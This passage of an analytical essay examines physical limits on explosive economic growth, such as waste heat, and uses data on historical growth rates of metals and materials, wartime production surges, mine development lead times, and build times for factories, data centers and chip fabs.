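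The equations also start from the wrong temperature, though this matters less. They imply 255 kelvins (−18 °C), the temperature at which the Earth as a whole appears to radiate into space. The greenhouse effect keeps the surface about 33 °C warmer than that. Correcting this shortens the time to boiling from 67 years to 62.

The climate would become intolerable long before boiling, so boiling is a strange threshold to use. If all energy use grew 15% a year, heat from human activity would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in 27 years. Data center trends don't justify assuming 15% growth for the whole world, but an economy in explosive growth could well exceed that rate. Although the paper is weak as a forecast, its basic arithmetic holds for that scenario.

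The same is true of Balbi and Lingam's result that a planet loses habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows 1% a year. This time is inversely proportional to the continuous growth rate, so 30% growth would shorten it to about 40 years. Zhu and Zhu predict that heat will be the main bottleneck for AI within decades, but their prediction can't be checked because they give neither a growth rate nor a value for the limit.

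### Sea and space

Using the oceans as well would multiply the available area by about 3.5, which is less than two doublings. Floating panels would add hardly any heat, unlike panels in a desert, because open water reflects very little sunlight.

Space offers much more sunlight, since the Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts, enough for 31 further doublings. Power beamed down to the surface would still end up as heat there, so only industry that moved off the planet would escape the heat limit. That industry would have to radiate its waste heat, because a vacuum carries none away. Zhu and Zhu expect orbital data centres using gigawatts of power to need radiators covering several square kilometres.

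## How fast mining, metals and wartime production have grown

Limits on land and waste heat allow world industry to double roughly four to six more times. Past growth in production gives some idea of how quickly that could happen.

The table shows how fast world output of four basic materials has grown. Each "fastest decade" runs from one year ending in zero to the next. The steel figures come from *World Steel in Figures 2026* (worldsteel, 2026), an industry association's yearbook. Its series starts in 1950, so it leaves out the industry's early growth. *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026) estimates 2025 aluminum output at 74 million tonnes, and *Cement* (Hatfield, 2026) estimates cement output that year at 3.8 billion tonnes.

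| Material | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Fastest decade | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1950–2025 | 3.1% | 23 years | 1950–60 | 6.3% | 11 years |
| Copper | 1900–2025 | 3.1% | 23 years | 1900–10 | about 6% | 12 years |
| Aluminium | 1900–2025 | 7.7% | 9 years | 1900–10 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Cement | 1926–2025 | 4.2% | 17 years | 1950–60 | 9.1% | 8 years |

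Only aluminium came anywhere near 30% a year, and it did so when the industry was tiny. World output rose from 6,800 tonnes in 1900 to 45,000 in 1910, or about 21% a year. Today's smelters produce as much as that increase in under five hours. In the 1950s, output tripled from about 1.5 million tonnes, growing about 12% a year.

Cement output grew by 16% a year between 1945 and 1955, well above the 9.1% in the table. But the world made only about half as much cement in 1945 as in 1939, so much of this growth was recovery from the war. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth excludes this kind of recovery.

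Total mining output has grown more slowly than output of any of the four materials. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *World Mining Data 2026* puts it at 11.3 billion tonnes in 2000 and 19.4 billion in 2024. It therefore grew 2.3% a year, a rate that doubles output every 31 years.

### Lithium, nickel and polysilicon

Lithium mining has recently come close to the pace of explosive growth. National shares in IISD's *Commodity Profile Lithium* (2026) imply that world output was about 32,500 tonnes in 2015. Jaskula's *Lithium* (2026) estimates 290,000 tonnes for 2025, excluding the United States, which has one commercial-scale operation. Output therefore grew about 24% a year, doubling roughly every three years. In 2025 it grew by 31%.

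Jaskula attributes the jump in 2025 partly to the high prices of 2021 to early 2023, so mining companies were still responding to prices that had ended two years before. Battery-grade lithium carbonate averaged $63,700 a tonne in 2022 and $9,000 in 2025. Some producers cut output or postponed expansions in 2025 because of the low price, while others opened new capacity.

Indonesia's nickel mines more than tripled their output in five years. They produced roughly 0.8 million tonnes in 2020 and, according to *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026), 2.6 million in 2025, two-thirds of the world total. World output grew only about 9% a year over the same period, because cheap Indonesian metal drove other producers out of the market. Australian output fell by 54% in 2025 alone after several companies shut unprofitable mines. Supply has exceeded demand since 2022, and in February 2026 Indonesia's government cut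 the year's ore quota by about 30%, according to *Indonesia's 30% Cut in Nickel Ore Quotas Triggers Global Price Surge* (SunSirs, 2026).

Production of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, grew faster than that of either metal. Chinese output rose from about 0.4 million tonnes in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024, or 46% a year. Polysilicon is made in chemical plants, so producers did not have to find and develop an ore body for each expansion. By 2024 they had built far more capacity than solar manufacturers needed. Prices fell below many producers' costs, and output dropped in 2025.

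These are large percentages of small quantities. Lithium's 31% growth in 2025 amounted to 68,000 tonnes. A 30% rise in steel output in one year would add 555 million tonnes, nearly as much as annual output grew from 2000 to 2010.

### Steel and cement in China

China's steel boom after 2000 is the best example of fast growth from a large base. Chinese mills made about 128 million tonnes of steel in 2000, already 15% of the world's output. They made about 356 million in 2005 and 639 million in 2010. Output grew by an average of nearly 23% a year from 2000 to 2005, fast enough to double in 3.4 years, and by 12% a year from 2005 to 2010.

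China's cement output rose 12% a year, from about 600 million tonnes in 2000 to 1.9 billion in 2010, and stayed high for another decade. Ritchie, in *China uses as much cement in two years as the US did*, calculates that China made 4.9 billion tonnes in 2020 and 2021 together, compared with 4.2 billion in the United States in the entire twentieth century.

World steel output grew by only 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2010, because output outside China grew by about 1% a year. China accounted for almost nine-tenths of the increase. A country can grow much faster than the world for a decade, but world output grows that fast only if most other countries do the same.

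China had the money and the workers for such a boom. Investment rose from about a third of national output in 2000 to nearly half by 2011. By 2010, around 240 million people from rural areas were working outside farming, many on building sites and in factories, so labour was far less scarce than it is in most rich countries.

China also relied on other countries' mines. In 2024 it imported 1.24 billion tonnes of iron ore, about four-fifths of what its mills used, according to worldsteel. Mines in Australia and Brazil had to expand to supply China.

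Falling demand ended the boom. Chinese steel output peaked at about 1.06 billion tonnes in 2020 and had fallen to 961 million by 2025. Steel use fell 17% between 2021 and 2025. The OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* links the latest fall to China's continued property slump. Cement output fell in 2025 to its lowest level since 2010, according to SunSirs' *2025 Cement Output Drops to 1.693 Billion Tons*. Kilns that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement, ran at 48% of capacity that year, according to SunSirs' *The Cement Industry in 2026* (2026), and government guidelines prohibit new cement capacity.

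One would expect such a decline after a country has built most of the housing and infrastructure it wants. Buildings last for decades, so the steel mills needed to build a country's stock in twenty years can produce more than is needed to maintain it afterwards. Even after the fall, China used 562 kg of steel per person in 2025, compared with 262 kg in the United States.

Government policy limits China's aluminium output. Chinese smelters made 45 million tonnes in 2025 and, by Merrill's figures, had no spare capacity. The government has capped smelting capacity at about that level, though it could lift the cap. AL Circle's *Slower growth, faster realignment* describes the cap as one of two structural limits on world supply.

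### Production under wartime demand

Wars show how fast manufacturers can increase production when a government will buy almost everything they make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares yearly growth in production before and after six sudden rises in demand. A multiplier of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column converts the report's multipliers into doubling times.

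| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
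| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

FPV (first-person view) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Denain and Rivière also report that FPV production grew from artisan workshops to more than 2 million units a year. That is far faster than the 32% growth in the FPV row, so the row may describe a broader category of drone.

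American manufacturers increased wartime production partly by converting factories. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and used their buildings, workers and some of their machine tools for weapons. Denain and Rivière estimate that retooling a car assembly plant in the United States now takes six to ten months.

The Soviet Union moved much of its tank industry east by rail in 1941 as the German army advanced. The Kharkiv tank works was assembling tanks in the Urals by the end of the year, partly from components it had brought with it. A tractor factory in Chelyabinsk switched to making tanks.

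Some new plants opened quickly, but reaching full production took longer. Chrysler broke ground on a tank factory near Detroit in September 1940 and finished its first tank there in April 1941. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and completed the first bomber in the autumn of 1942, but the plant did not reach its planned rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. More than half of the time from the start of construction to full output came after the first bomber was finished.

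Japan's advance in Asia had cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, so the government paid for 51 synthetic rubber plants. Denain and Rivière note that even with that money and urgency, the industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Artillery shell production first grew at existing plants. The German arms company Rheinmetall then built a new shell factory in Lower Saxony, which opened in August 2025, about 18 months after work began.

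Output of the materials used in weapons grew at very different rates. American steel output rose by only about a third between 1940 and 1944, or less than 8% a year, while tank output more than quadrupled each year. Halting production of cars, appliances and buildings freed up most of the steel for tanks. But aircraft needed far more aluminium than civilian industry had been using, so the government financed new smelters. Aluminium output rose from under 0.2 million tonnes in 1940 to over 0.8 million in 1943, or about 65% a year.

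Aluminium is the most impressive wartime case of rapid growth despite physical limits. Smelters are heavy plants that use enormous amounts of electricity, yet their output quadrupled in three years with 1940s technology. This was possible because new federal dams were supplying power and the smelters were a small part of the economy.

A wartime expansion can be temporary. American cement output rose from 21 million tonnes in 1939 to 31 million in 1942, when contractors were building war plants and bases. It had halved by 1944, as labour and materials moved to weapons production.

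### Why weapons grew faster than the economy

In their closest comparisons, Denain and Rivière find that a demand shock raised the yearly output multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For fighter planes, the multiplier was 2.8 with the shock and 1.25 without it, a factor of 2.2. The range excludes rubber, where the factor was 4.65, and drones, where it was about 1.2. If the same range applied to robots, output of well-established types could double every 10 to 16 months.

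They say it's unclear whether these cases overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. A machine that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any weapon has. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, whereas a robot manufacturer would have to outbid other buyers.

The same factor can't describe an entire economy. American output adjusted for inflation grew by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, whereas applying the factor to an economy growing 3% a year would give growth of 44% to 127%. The wartime growth was extraordinarily fast, and it began with about one worker in seven unemployed in 1940. Tank production could grow twenty times faster because it drew people, metal and floor space from the rest of the economy.

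### Limited demand and scarce labour

Peacetime growth in output mostly reflects demand. In 2025, steel plants worldwide ran at 76% of capacity, according to the OECD. Global Energy Monitor's *Global Cement and Concrete Tracker* (2026) counts 5.65 billion tonnes of operating cement capacity, about 50% more than the world produced in 2025. India, where demand is still rising, produced 10% more steel in 2025, while world steel output fell by 2%. S&P Global reported that world steel output fell again in the first half of 2026, by 0.7%.

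A 3% growth rate under these conditions provides little evidence of how fast producers could expand if demand were much higher. But using idle capacity would raise output only once. Running every steel plant at full capacity would raise output by about 32%, roughly one year of explosive growth, and using all the spare cement capacity would cover about a year and a half. After that, growth would depend on how fast builders could add plants, and the years of weak demand provide little evidence about that either.

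Labour shortages are harder to find in the operation of these industries. Hatfield estimates that about 13,000 people work in American cement plants and their quarries, which make 84 million tonnes a year. Flanagan gives the same number of workers for copper mines and plants that produce a million tonnes a year. Replacing these workers with robots would save relatively little money and add little to the capacity of a kiln or mill. Automation could matter much more in building plants and making their equipment, but these figures don't include the people who do that work.

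So growth faster than the historical rates may be possible, but those rates don't prove it. No global industry the size of steel has ever grown 30% a year for several years, and the cases that came close were small or drew heavily on the rest of the economy.

An automated sector would have both of those advantages at first. Suppose its factories start by using 1% of the world's steel, about 18 million tonnes a year, and double their purchases every year while everyone else buys as much as before. After five years they would need about 590 million tonnes a year. Today's idle steel plants could supply nearly all of the increase if they could all run at full capacity and get enough ore. The next doubling would take another 590 million tonnes of yearly output, about as much as the world added between 2000 and 2010, and work on the mines and mills would have to start years in advance.

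## How long it takes to open a mine or a refinery

A new mine takes an average of 16 years to get from discovery to first production, according to *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), the latest edition of a yearly S&P Global study, which covers 232 mines and mining projects. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 65,000-fold in that time. But construction accounts for only a small part of the 16 years.

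### The stages before first production

Exploration starts with maps, soil samples and surveys from aircraft. Where the results look promising, the company drills narrow holes and tests the rock. A few holes may show that metal is there, but it can take hundreds to estimate how much there is. Engineers then write a feasibility study, in which they choose a mining method, design the plant and estimate the cost. Meanwhile the company applies for permits and looks for lenders. Next, builders put in roads, power lines, a mill and a dam for waste, while miners dig down to the ore. After production starts, the mine ramps up to the planned rate.

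Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, break down the average for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

| Metal (number of mines) | Discovery, exploration and studies | Wait for the decision to build | Construction | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
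| All mines (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

Construction takes about a seventh of the time needed to open a mine. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports figures similar to S&P's in *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2022). The 35 major mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took an average of 12.5 years from discovery through feasibility studies, 1.8 years for construction planning and 2.6 years from construction to production. This only weakly confirms S&P's figures, because the IEA drew on S&P's data. The "4-5 years for the construction phase" in the IEA's *Reliable supply of minerals* appears to include almost two years of planning.

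### What the averages hide

The lead times in these studies can include years when a deposit lies idle. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years to open, 12 of them after the feasibility studies (Manalo 2023). The project changed owners several times and had trouble raising money. Many slow nickel projects date from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, when low prices may have discouraged lenders. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia took 32 years, partly because its backers struggled to secure funds, according to Manalo (2024). Strong and lasting demand for metal would remove much of this waiting without new technology.

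Averages also depend heavily on whether they include stalled projects. Only three of the 127 mines are American, and they took 13 years on average, less than mines in Australia (15) or Canada (16). Bonakdarpour and colleagues then added projects still in development, which enlarged the sample to 268, and assumed that those without a projected opening date would open in 2030. The American average rose to 29 years, the Canadian to 27 and the Australian to 20. The National Mining Association, a US industry group, supported the study, though S&P Global says the association supplied no data. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) uses a different sample and puts the American average at 19.1 years.

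Some countries open mines much faster. Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Laos average roughly 10 to 15 years in the larger sample, according to Mining Weekly's *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says*.

In the 2026 edition, the 203 operating mines took 14 years on average, while Manalo expects the 29 unfinished projects to take nearly 30. Manalo calls this five times the lead time of the 1990s, but the study includes only operating mines discovered since 1990. A mine that opened in 1999 could therefore have taken at most nine years, while one that opened in 2025 could have taken 35. Lead times may well have risen, but the cutoff greatly exaggerates the increase.

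Expanding an existing mine is faster than opening a new one, because the company already knows the ore and has roads and power. S&P's 2023 sample left out satellite mines that use a neighbour's infrastructure. At the time of the IEA's study, the Greenbushes lithium mine in Australia and the brine operation at Salar de Atacama in Chile were each expanding capacity more than 2.5-fold. Together, these expansions would add output equal to over 70% of the world's lithium production at the time. Copper production can grow less this way, because output at many of the largest copper mines has peaked or soon will.

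### A slow mine and several fast ones

The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona, discovered in 1995, lies deep beneath land that Native American tribes consider sacred. Its owners, Rio Tinto and BHP, say it could meet up to a quarter of American copper demand. Federal environmental review began in 2013, according to Resolution Copper's *Myths and Facts*. The US Forest Service published its final impact statement in January 2021 and withdrew it six weeks later. Congress approved a land exchange in 2014, but the company and the Forest Service completed it only in March 2026, after a court ruled in their favour, according to Rio Tinto's *Resolution Copper completes historic land exchange*. The project still needs state permits, and production may not begin until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after discovery.

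The technical work isn't finished either. The $144 million that Rio Tinto approved for the Resolution Copper project will pay for feasibility studies and final engineering (Smith, 2026). International Mining (2026) describes new drilling and contracts to prepare two shafts for underground development. The company had little reason to hurry this work before it owned the land. The USDA, the Forest Service's parent department, reviewed a mine plan in which production starts in the sixth year and construction continues into the ninth. Physical work would therefore take about five of the 40 years before first production, plus the time already spent on the shafts.

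Those shafts took years to complete. Miners began the No. 10 shaft in 2008 and reached its final depth of 2,116 metres in November 2014 (Copper Area News, 2014), an average of about a metre a day. The company also used the shaft to study the rock. Work to deepen a second, older shaft began in 2017, according to Resolution Copper's *Number 9 Shaft Development* (2020). The project repaired that shaft and added about 640 metres, and Resolution Copper (2025) announced its completion eight years later.

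Shaft sinking can go much faster. In 1962, miners at Buffelsfontein in South Africa deepened a shaft by 381 metres in one month. At that pace, the No. 10 shaft would have taken less than six months. Few mines could match this record today, but it shows that the rock alone doesn't explain a rate of one metre a day.

Weda Bay, a nickel project in Indonesia, was slow to start but very fast to build. Explorers found the deposit in the 1990s, but the French company Eramet put off building a mine. Tsingshan, a Chinese steelmaker, joined the project in 2017. Construction of its industrial park began in 2018, and its furnaces produced the first nickel alloy in April 2020. Miners needed no shafts, because this kind of nickel ore forms by weathering near the surface. Money was also plentiful. The IEA estimates that Chinese companies had invested or committed about $30 billion across Indonesia's nickel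 industry. Much of the expansion relied on new coal power and cleared forest, which other governments might not allow.

Lithium mines have opened even faster. Pilbara Minerals bought the Pilgangoora site in Western Australia in 2014 and produced its first lithium concentrate there in 2018. In Zimbabwe, the Chinese company Huayou bought the Arcadia project in April 2022 and began trial production in March 2023. That period of less than a year covers only construction, because the previous owner had been exploring the deposit since 2016 and had finished the main studies. The full lead time was closer to seven years.

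Copper mines can also open quickly. Drillers found the Kakula deposit in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2016, next to a known deposit, and the mine opened in 2021. The mine is underground, but its ore is unusually rich and much shallower than Resolution's.

### Smelters and refineries

A company can build a refinery without first discovering a mineral deposit. It can pick a site near a port, copy a design that works elsewhere and buy material from many mines. Chinese polysilicon producers had the same advantage.

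Copper smelting is the clearest evidence that processing plants can expand faster than mines. China has accounted for over 90% of the growth in world copper smelting since 2005, and its share of capacity rose from about 15% to 50% by 2025, according to the *Executive summary* of the IEA's 2026 minerals outlook. Smelters normally charge mining companies a fee for each tonne of concentrate they process. In 2026 the benchmark fee fell to zero because smelters had expanded rapidly while concentrate was scarce.

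Outside China, processing has expanded more slowly than mining. Existing and announced rare-earth refineries there could handle only about two-thirds of the ore that the IEA expects mines outside China to produce by 2035. Investors have reason to hold back, since a refinery outside the dominant refining country costs 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run.

Some of the extra cost comes from missing suppliers and skills. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* reports that only one or two specialised companies supply equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. Once the equipment arrives, operators often need a long time to adjust the process until the product is pure enough for batteries, magnets or chips.

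A lithium refinery at Kwinana, in Western Australia, was slow to reach full production even though its owner, Tianqi, was an experienced Chinese refiner. Tianqi started construction in 2016, made its first lithium hydroxide in 2021 and reached battery grade in 2022. In early 2025 it abandoned a planned second unit, while the first was still running well below capacity. In Australia, Tianqi lacked the trained workers and nearby suppliers that Chinese plants can rely on.

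Rare earths are even harder to refine, because the elements are so chemically similar that plants have to pass them through hundreds of tanks of solvent to separate them. The American company Molycorp rebuilt the processing plant at the Mountain Pass mine in California but went bankrupt in 2015, before the plant reached its planned output. MP Materials, which took over the mine, began separating magnet metals there in 2023. In 2024 it produced about 1,300 tonnes of its main product, roughly a fifth of the planned yearly rate.

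Experience can shorten ramp-up a great deal. According to the IEA's 2022 study, nickel plants that dissolve ore in hot acid under pressure tend to take four to five years to reach 80% of capacity. The Ramu plant in Papua New Guinea, which a Chinese engineering firm designed, opened in 2012 and took about that long. The same firm then worked on a plant on Indonesia's Obi island, which opened in 2021 and reached full output within a year. Such knowledge can spread quickly once somebody has it, but the engineers gained it by running a plant below capacity for several years.

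### What could shorten each stage

| Stage | More workers and machines | Better analysis and design by AI | Changes in law or consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and drilling | More rigs at once | Better choice of where to drill | Access to land |
| Feasibility study | More laboratories and test plants | Faster design and costing | Little effect |
| Permits | More staff to review applications | Faster paperwork | Largest effect |
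| Finance | Little effect | More reliable cost estimates | Loan guarantees, stable rules |
| Construction | Largest effect | Better scheduling | Longer working hours, fewer lawsuits |
| Ramp-up | More technicians and spare parts | Faster adjustment of the process | Little effect |

Faster permits would help, but probably less than mining companies suggest. Manalo's 2023 edition puts permitting at seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Australia and Canada. Yet Canada's average lead time, including unfinished projects, is only two years shorter than the US average. Permits also don't guarantee public consent. Ecuador's government licensed the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025, faced immediate protests and revoked the licence that October.

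AI has helped geologists find ore for decades. In the early 1980s a program called Prospector correctly predicted where drillers would find more molybdenum at Mount Tolman in Washington state, but nobody has mined it. KoBold Metals, a Californian company that uses machine learning to choose where to drill, said in February 2024 that its Mingomba deposit in Zambia was one of the world's largest high-grade copper deposits. Earlier explorers had found Mingomba, and KoBold showed how big and rich it is. KoBold hoped to start production in the early 2030s. The IEA reports that venture capital for AI exploration and extraction grew in 2025, but this doesn't show that lead times are getting shorter.

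Companies already know of many deposits they haven't developed, so better exploration would not remove the main delay at present. Langford, writing in the trade magazine *Skillings*, cites a count of 907 critical-minerals projects in Australia, of which only 13 were expected to reach a final investment decision within two to four years. During rapid growth, companies could start with deposits like these while exploring for later ones, although many of the known deposits may be too small or low-grade to be worth mining.

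Some physical work would remain even with perfect information and immediate consent. At an open pit, miners first have to remove the overburden, the soil and barren rock above the ore. If there were 100 million tonnes of it, thirty trucks that each carried 300 tonnes and made 40 trips a day would need about nine months to move it. Sixty trucks, with or without drivers, could halve that time, but eventually the pit would be too crowded to add more.

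Sinking a shaft is harder to speed up with extra machines, because only a few fit at the bottom. Sinking several shafts at once lets miners bring up more ore later but doesn't get them to it any sooner. Lithium brine is slow to process because it sits in evaporation ponds for hundreds of days. Direct extraction, which takes lithium out of the brine chemically, would avoid most of that wait.

These differences would affect which deposits a fast-growing economy developed first. Shallow deposits with finished studies could start producing within a year or two of a decision to build, while a mine as deep as Resolution would probably take several years even with unlimited money. Companies can explore and apply for permits years before they need the metal, so only the construction time, not the full 16 years, has to be repeated for each doubling of output.

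## How long it takes to build factories, chip fabs and heavy plants

A mine takes a little over two years to build on average once its owners decide to go ahead. Many plants that use mined metal take about as long, but some car factories have opened in under a year and some nuclear reactors have taken more than fifteen years.

The table gives build times from the start of construction to first production, excluding time spent on permits. For nuclear reactors, the time runs from first concrete to first power on the grid. The figures for car plants come from Denain and Rivière, those for data centers from GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), and those for chip factories (fabs) from VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021).

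| Type of plant | Faster example | Slower example |
|---|---|---|
| Car assembly | China: usually 10–12 months | Western countries: 2 years or more |
| Batteries | Tesla, Shanghai (packs only): 9 months | CATL, Germany (cells): 3 years |
| Large AI data center | US: just over 1 year | US: 3.6 years |
| Chip fab | Japan, average: 1.6 years | US since 2010, average: 2.5 years |
| Steel mill | Shougang Jingtang, China: 2.2 years | Big River 2, Arkansas: 2.7 years |
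| Petrochemicals | Gulf Coast Growth Ventures, Texas: 2.5 years | Shell, Pennsylvania: 5 years |
| Gas power station | Siemens, Egypt: 2.3 years | Keadby 2, Britain: nearly 5 years |
| Nuclear reactor | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan: 3.2 years | Flamanville 3, France: 17 years |

The country where a plant is built explains only part of the variation in construction time. Both petrochemical plants are American, but the one in Texas took half as long as the one in Pennsylvania. Texas has long had many such plants and the crews to build them, while Shell had almost no existing petrochemical industry to draw on in Pennsylvania and also had to stop work during the pandemic.

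As at the Kwinana refinery, first production can come long before full output. The Swedish company Northvolt made its first battery cell at Skellefteå in December 2021, a little over two years after construction began. It planned to make 16 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, but in 2023 it made less than 1% of that, and it went bankrupt in March 2025. The building and machines were in place, but the workers could not get them to make good cells reliably.

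### Tesla in Shanghai and xAI in Memphis

Tesla's Shanghai car plant is the usual example of fast construction. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) reports that the plant took 168 working days to go from permits to power connection. Bloomberg calls that about six months, but with five-day weeks it is almost eight. Tesla broke ground in January 2019, announced trial production on 23 October and delivered its first cars at the end of December.

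The 168 days exclude land negotiations and site preparation, which began in December 2018 according to The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed*. They also exclude part of the plant, since InsideEVs' *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Construction Progress October 18, 2019* (2019) shows crews still working on another building after the power was on. Only about 30% of the parts in the first cars came from China, so Tesla did not have to wait for local suppliers to expand. The government also helped with quick approvals and loans from state-owned banks.

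Tesla nearly matched this speed with a grid battery factory nearby. Construction began in May 2024 and the first product came nine months later, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. The factory assembles packs from cells made elsewhere, so it skips cell production, where Northvolt failed.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI set a similar record in Memphis. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk's announcement that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips took 122 days from start to finish. xAI moved into a vacant appliance factory, so it did not have to put up a building. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that the company doubled the cluster in roughly 92 more days.

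The 122 days also exclude the time it took to manufacture the chips and to set up a permanent power supply. xAI ran the cluster on temporary gas turbines until a new substation delivered 150 megawatts from the grid. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) dates the completion of this phase to 1 May 2025, eight months after Musk's announcement.

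xAI used the same approach for its next data center. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, estimate that it installed 200 megawatts of cooling within six months, compared with 15 months for a project by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. But xAI had again bought an existing warehouse. It rented turbines for a disused power plant across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for up to 12 months without a permit.

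Both companies saved time by using existing buildings and equipment. A single company can do this easily, but an economy that doubled every year would soon run out of empty factories and spare turbines. For large data centers on new sites, the range of one to 3.6 years is a better guide. Epoch AI, which collected those timelines from satellite images and permits, assumes by default that the computers start running 150 days after the roof is finished. Builders need that time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

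### Inside a chip fab

Chip fabs are much harder to bring into production than car plants or data centers. The machines in a fab, called tools, build transistors on a silicon wafer layer by layer, in more than a thousand steps. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the tools stand in a cleanroom, where fans constantly push filtered air down from the ceiling.

Semiconductor Digest reports figures from Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on almost 300 fabs. A large new fab costs over $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building. The cleanroom covers 40,000 m² and holds 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections to pipes and cables. Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Finishing in 20 months would require about 10,000 people working 40 hours a week.

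Chipmaking tools arrive at a new fab only after crews have completed the building's own systems and engineers have then checked that temperature, pressure and humidity stay constant, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Many tools take hours or days to install and tune, but the most complex lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, can take months.

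Process qualification comes next. Engineers run test wafers through every step, measure the results and adjust the tools, and customers test their own designs on the new line. C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, says it takes about a year to go from the first tools to production, according to a report on SemiWiki.

Production begins while many of the chips are still faulty. The yield is the share that work. If defects land at random, it is

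Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.5 defects per cm², 61% of chips of 1 cm² work, but only 2% of chips of 8 cm², roughly the size of a large AI processor. Reducing defects to 0.1 per cm² raises these yields to 90% and 45%. Makers of AI chips therefore depend heavily on reducing defects, though they can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.

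Yield improves slowly because a wafer takes about three months to pass through all the steps of an advanced process. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long to see the full effect. Extra engineers can run more experiments at once, but they cannot make a wafer finish sooner. More machines would help, since wafers spend much of the three months waiting for a free one.

In April 2026 TSMC's Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up (Nenni, *TSMC to Elon Musk*, 2026). He was answering questions about a fab that Musk plans to build, and TSMC has an interest in discouraging rivals, but its own projects roughly fit those figures. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave a longer time of five to seven years, which includes developing a new generation of chip technology. Companies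 that copy an existing process can skip that development.

They can also copy much of what earlier engineers learned about yield. In October 2024 the president of TSMC's American business said early yields at its first Arizona fab were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

### Fab construction by country

VerWey used an industry database to calculate how long 635 fabs on new sites took from the start of construction to production. All started construction in 1990 or later and were producing by December 2020.

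| Region | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The slowest region took only a third longer to build a fab than the fastest, but the gap has widened. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's rose from 610 to 642. American companies had less practice in the 2010s, when they built 22 new fabs, compared with 55 in the 1990s. Size doesn't seem to affect construction time much. China's 32 largest fabs took 655 days on average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs.

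These averages have two weaknesses. A fab that began construction in 2018 is in the data only if it was finished by the end of 2020, so the figures for the last decade leave out slow recent projects. The averages also leave out extensions of existing fabs, which Samsung and TSMC often choose over building on new sites.

Exyte reports a bigger gap, with fabs taking 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan. Its American figure starts with permits and design, and the Taiwanese one seems to come from a single large fab. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow permits and to American builders not working round the clock. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz also stresses experience, saying that Taiwanese crews build fabs so often that they can work from drawings with half the detail Western crews need.

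TSMC has built fabs in several countries, which makes for a closer comparison.

| TSMC fab | Construction began | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Kumamoto 1, Japan | April 2022 | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2023 | not known | 2025 |
| Arizona 2 | 2022 | Late 2026 (planned) | Second half of 2027 (planned) |

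Z2Data's *Where Are the World's Most Advanced Semiconductor Fabs Being Built?* gives the Kaohsiung dates, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the tool date for the second Arizona fab.

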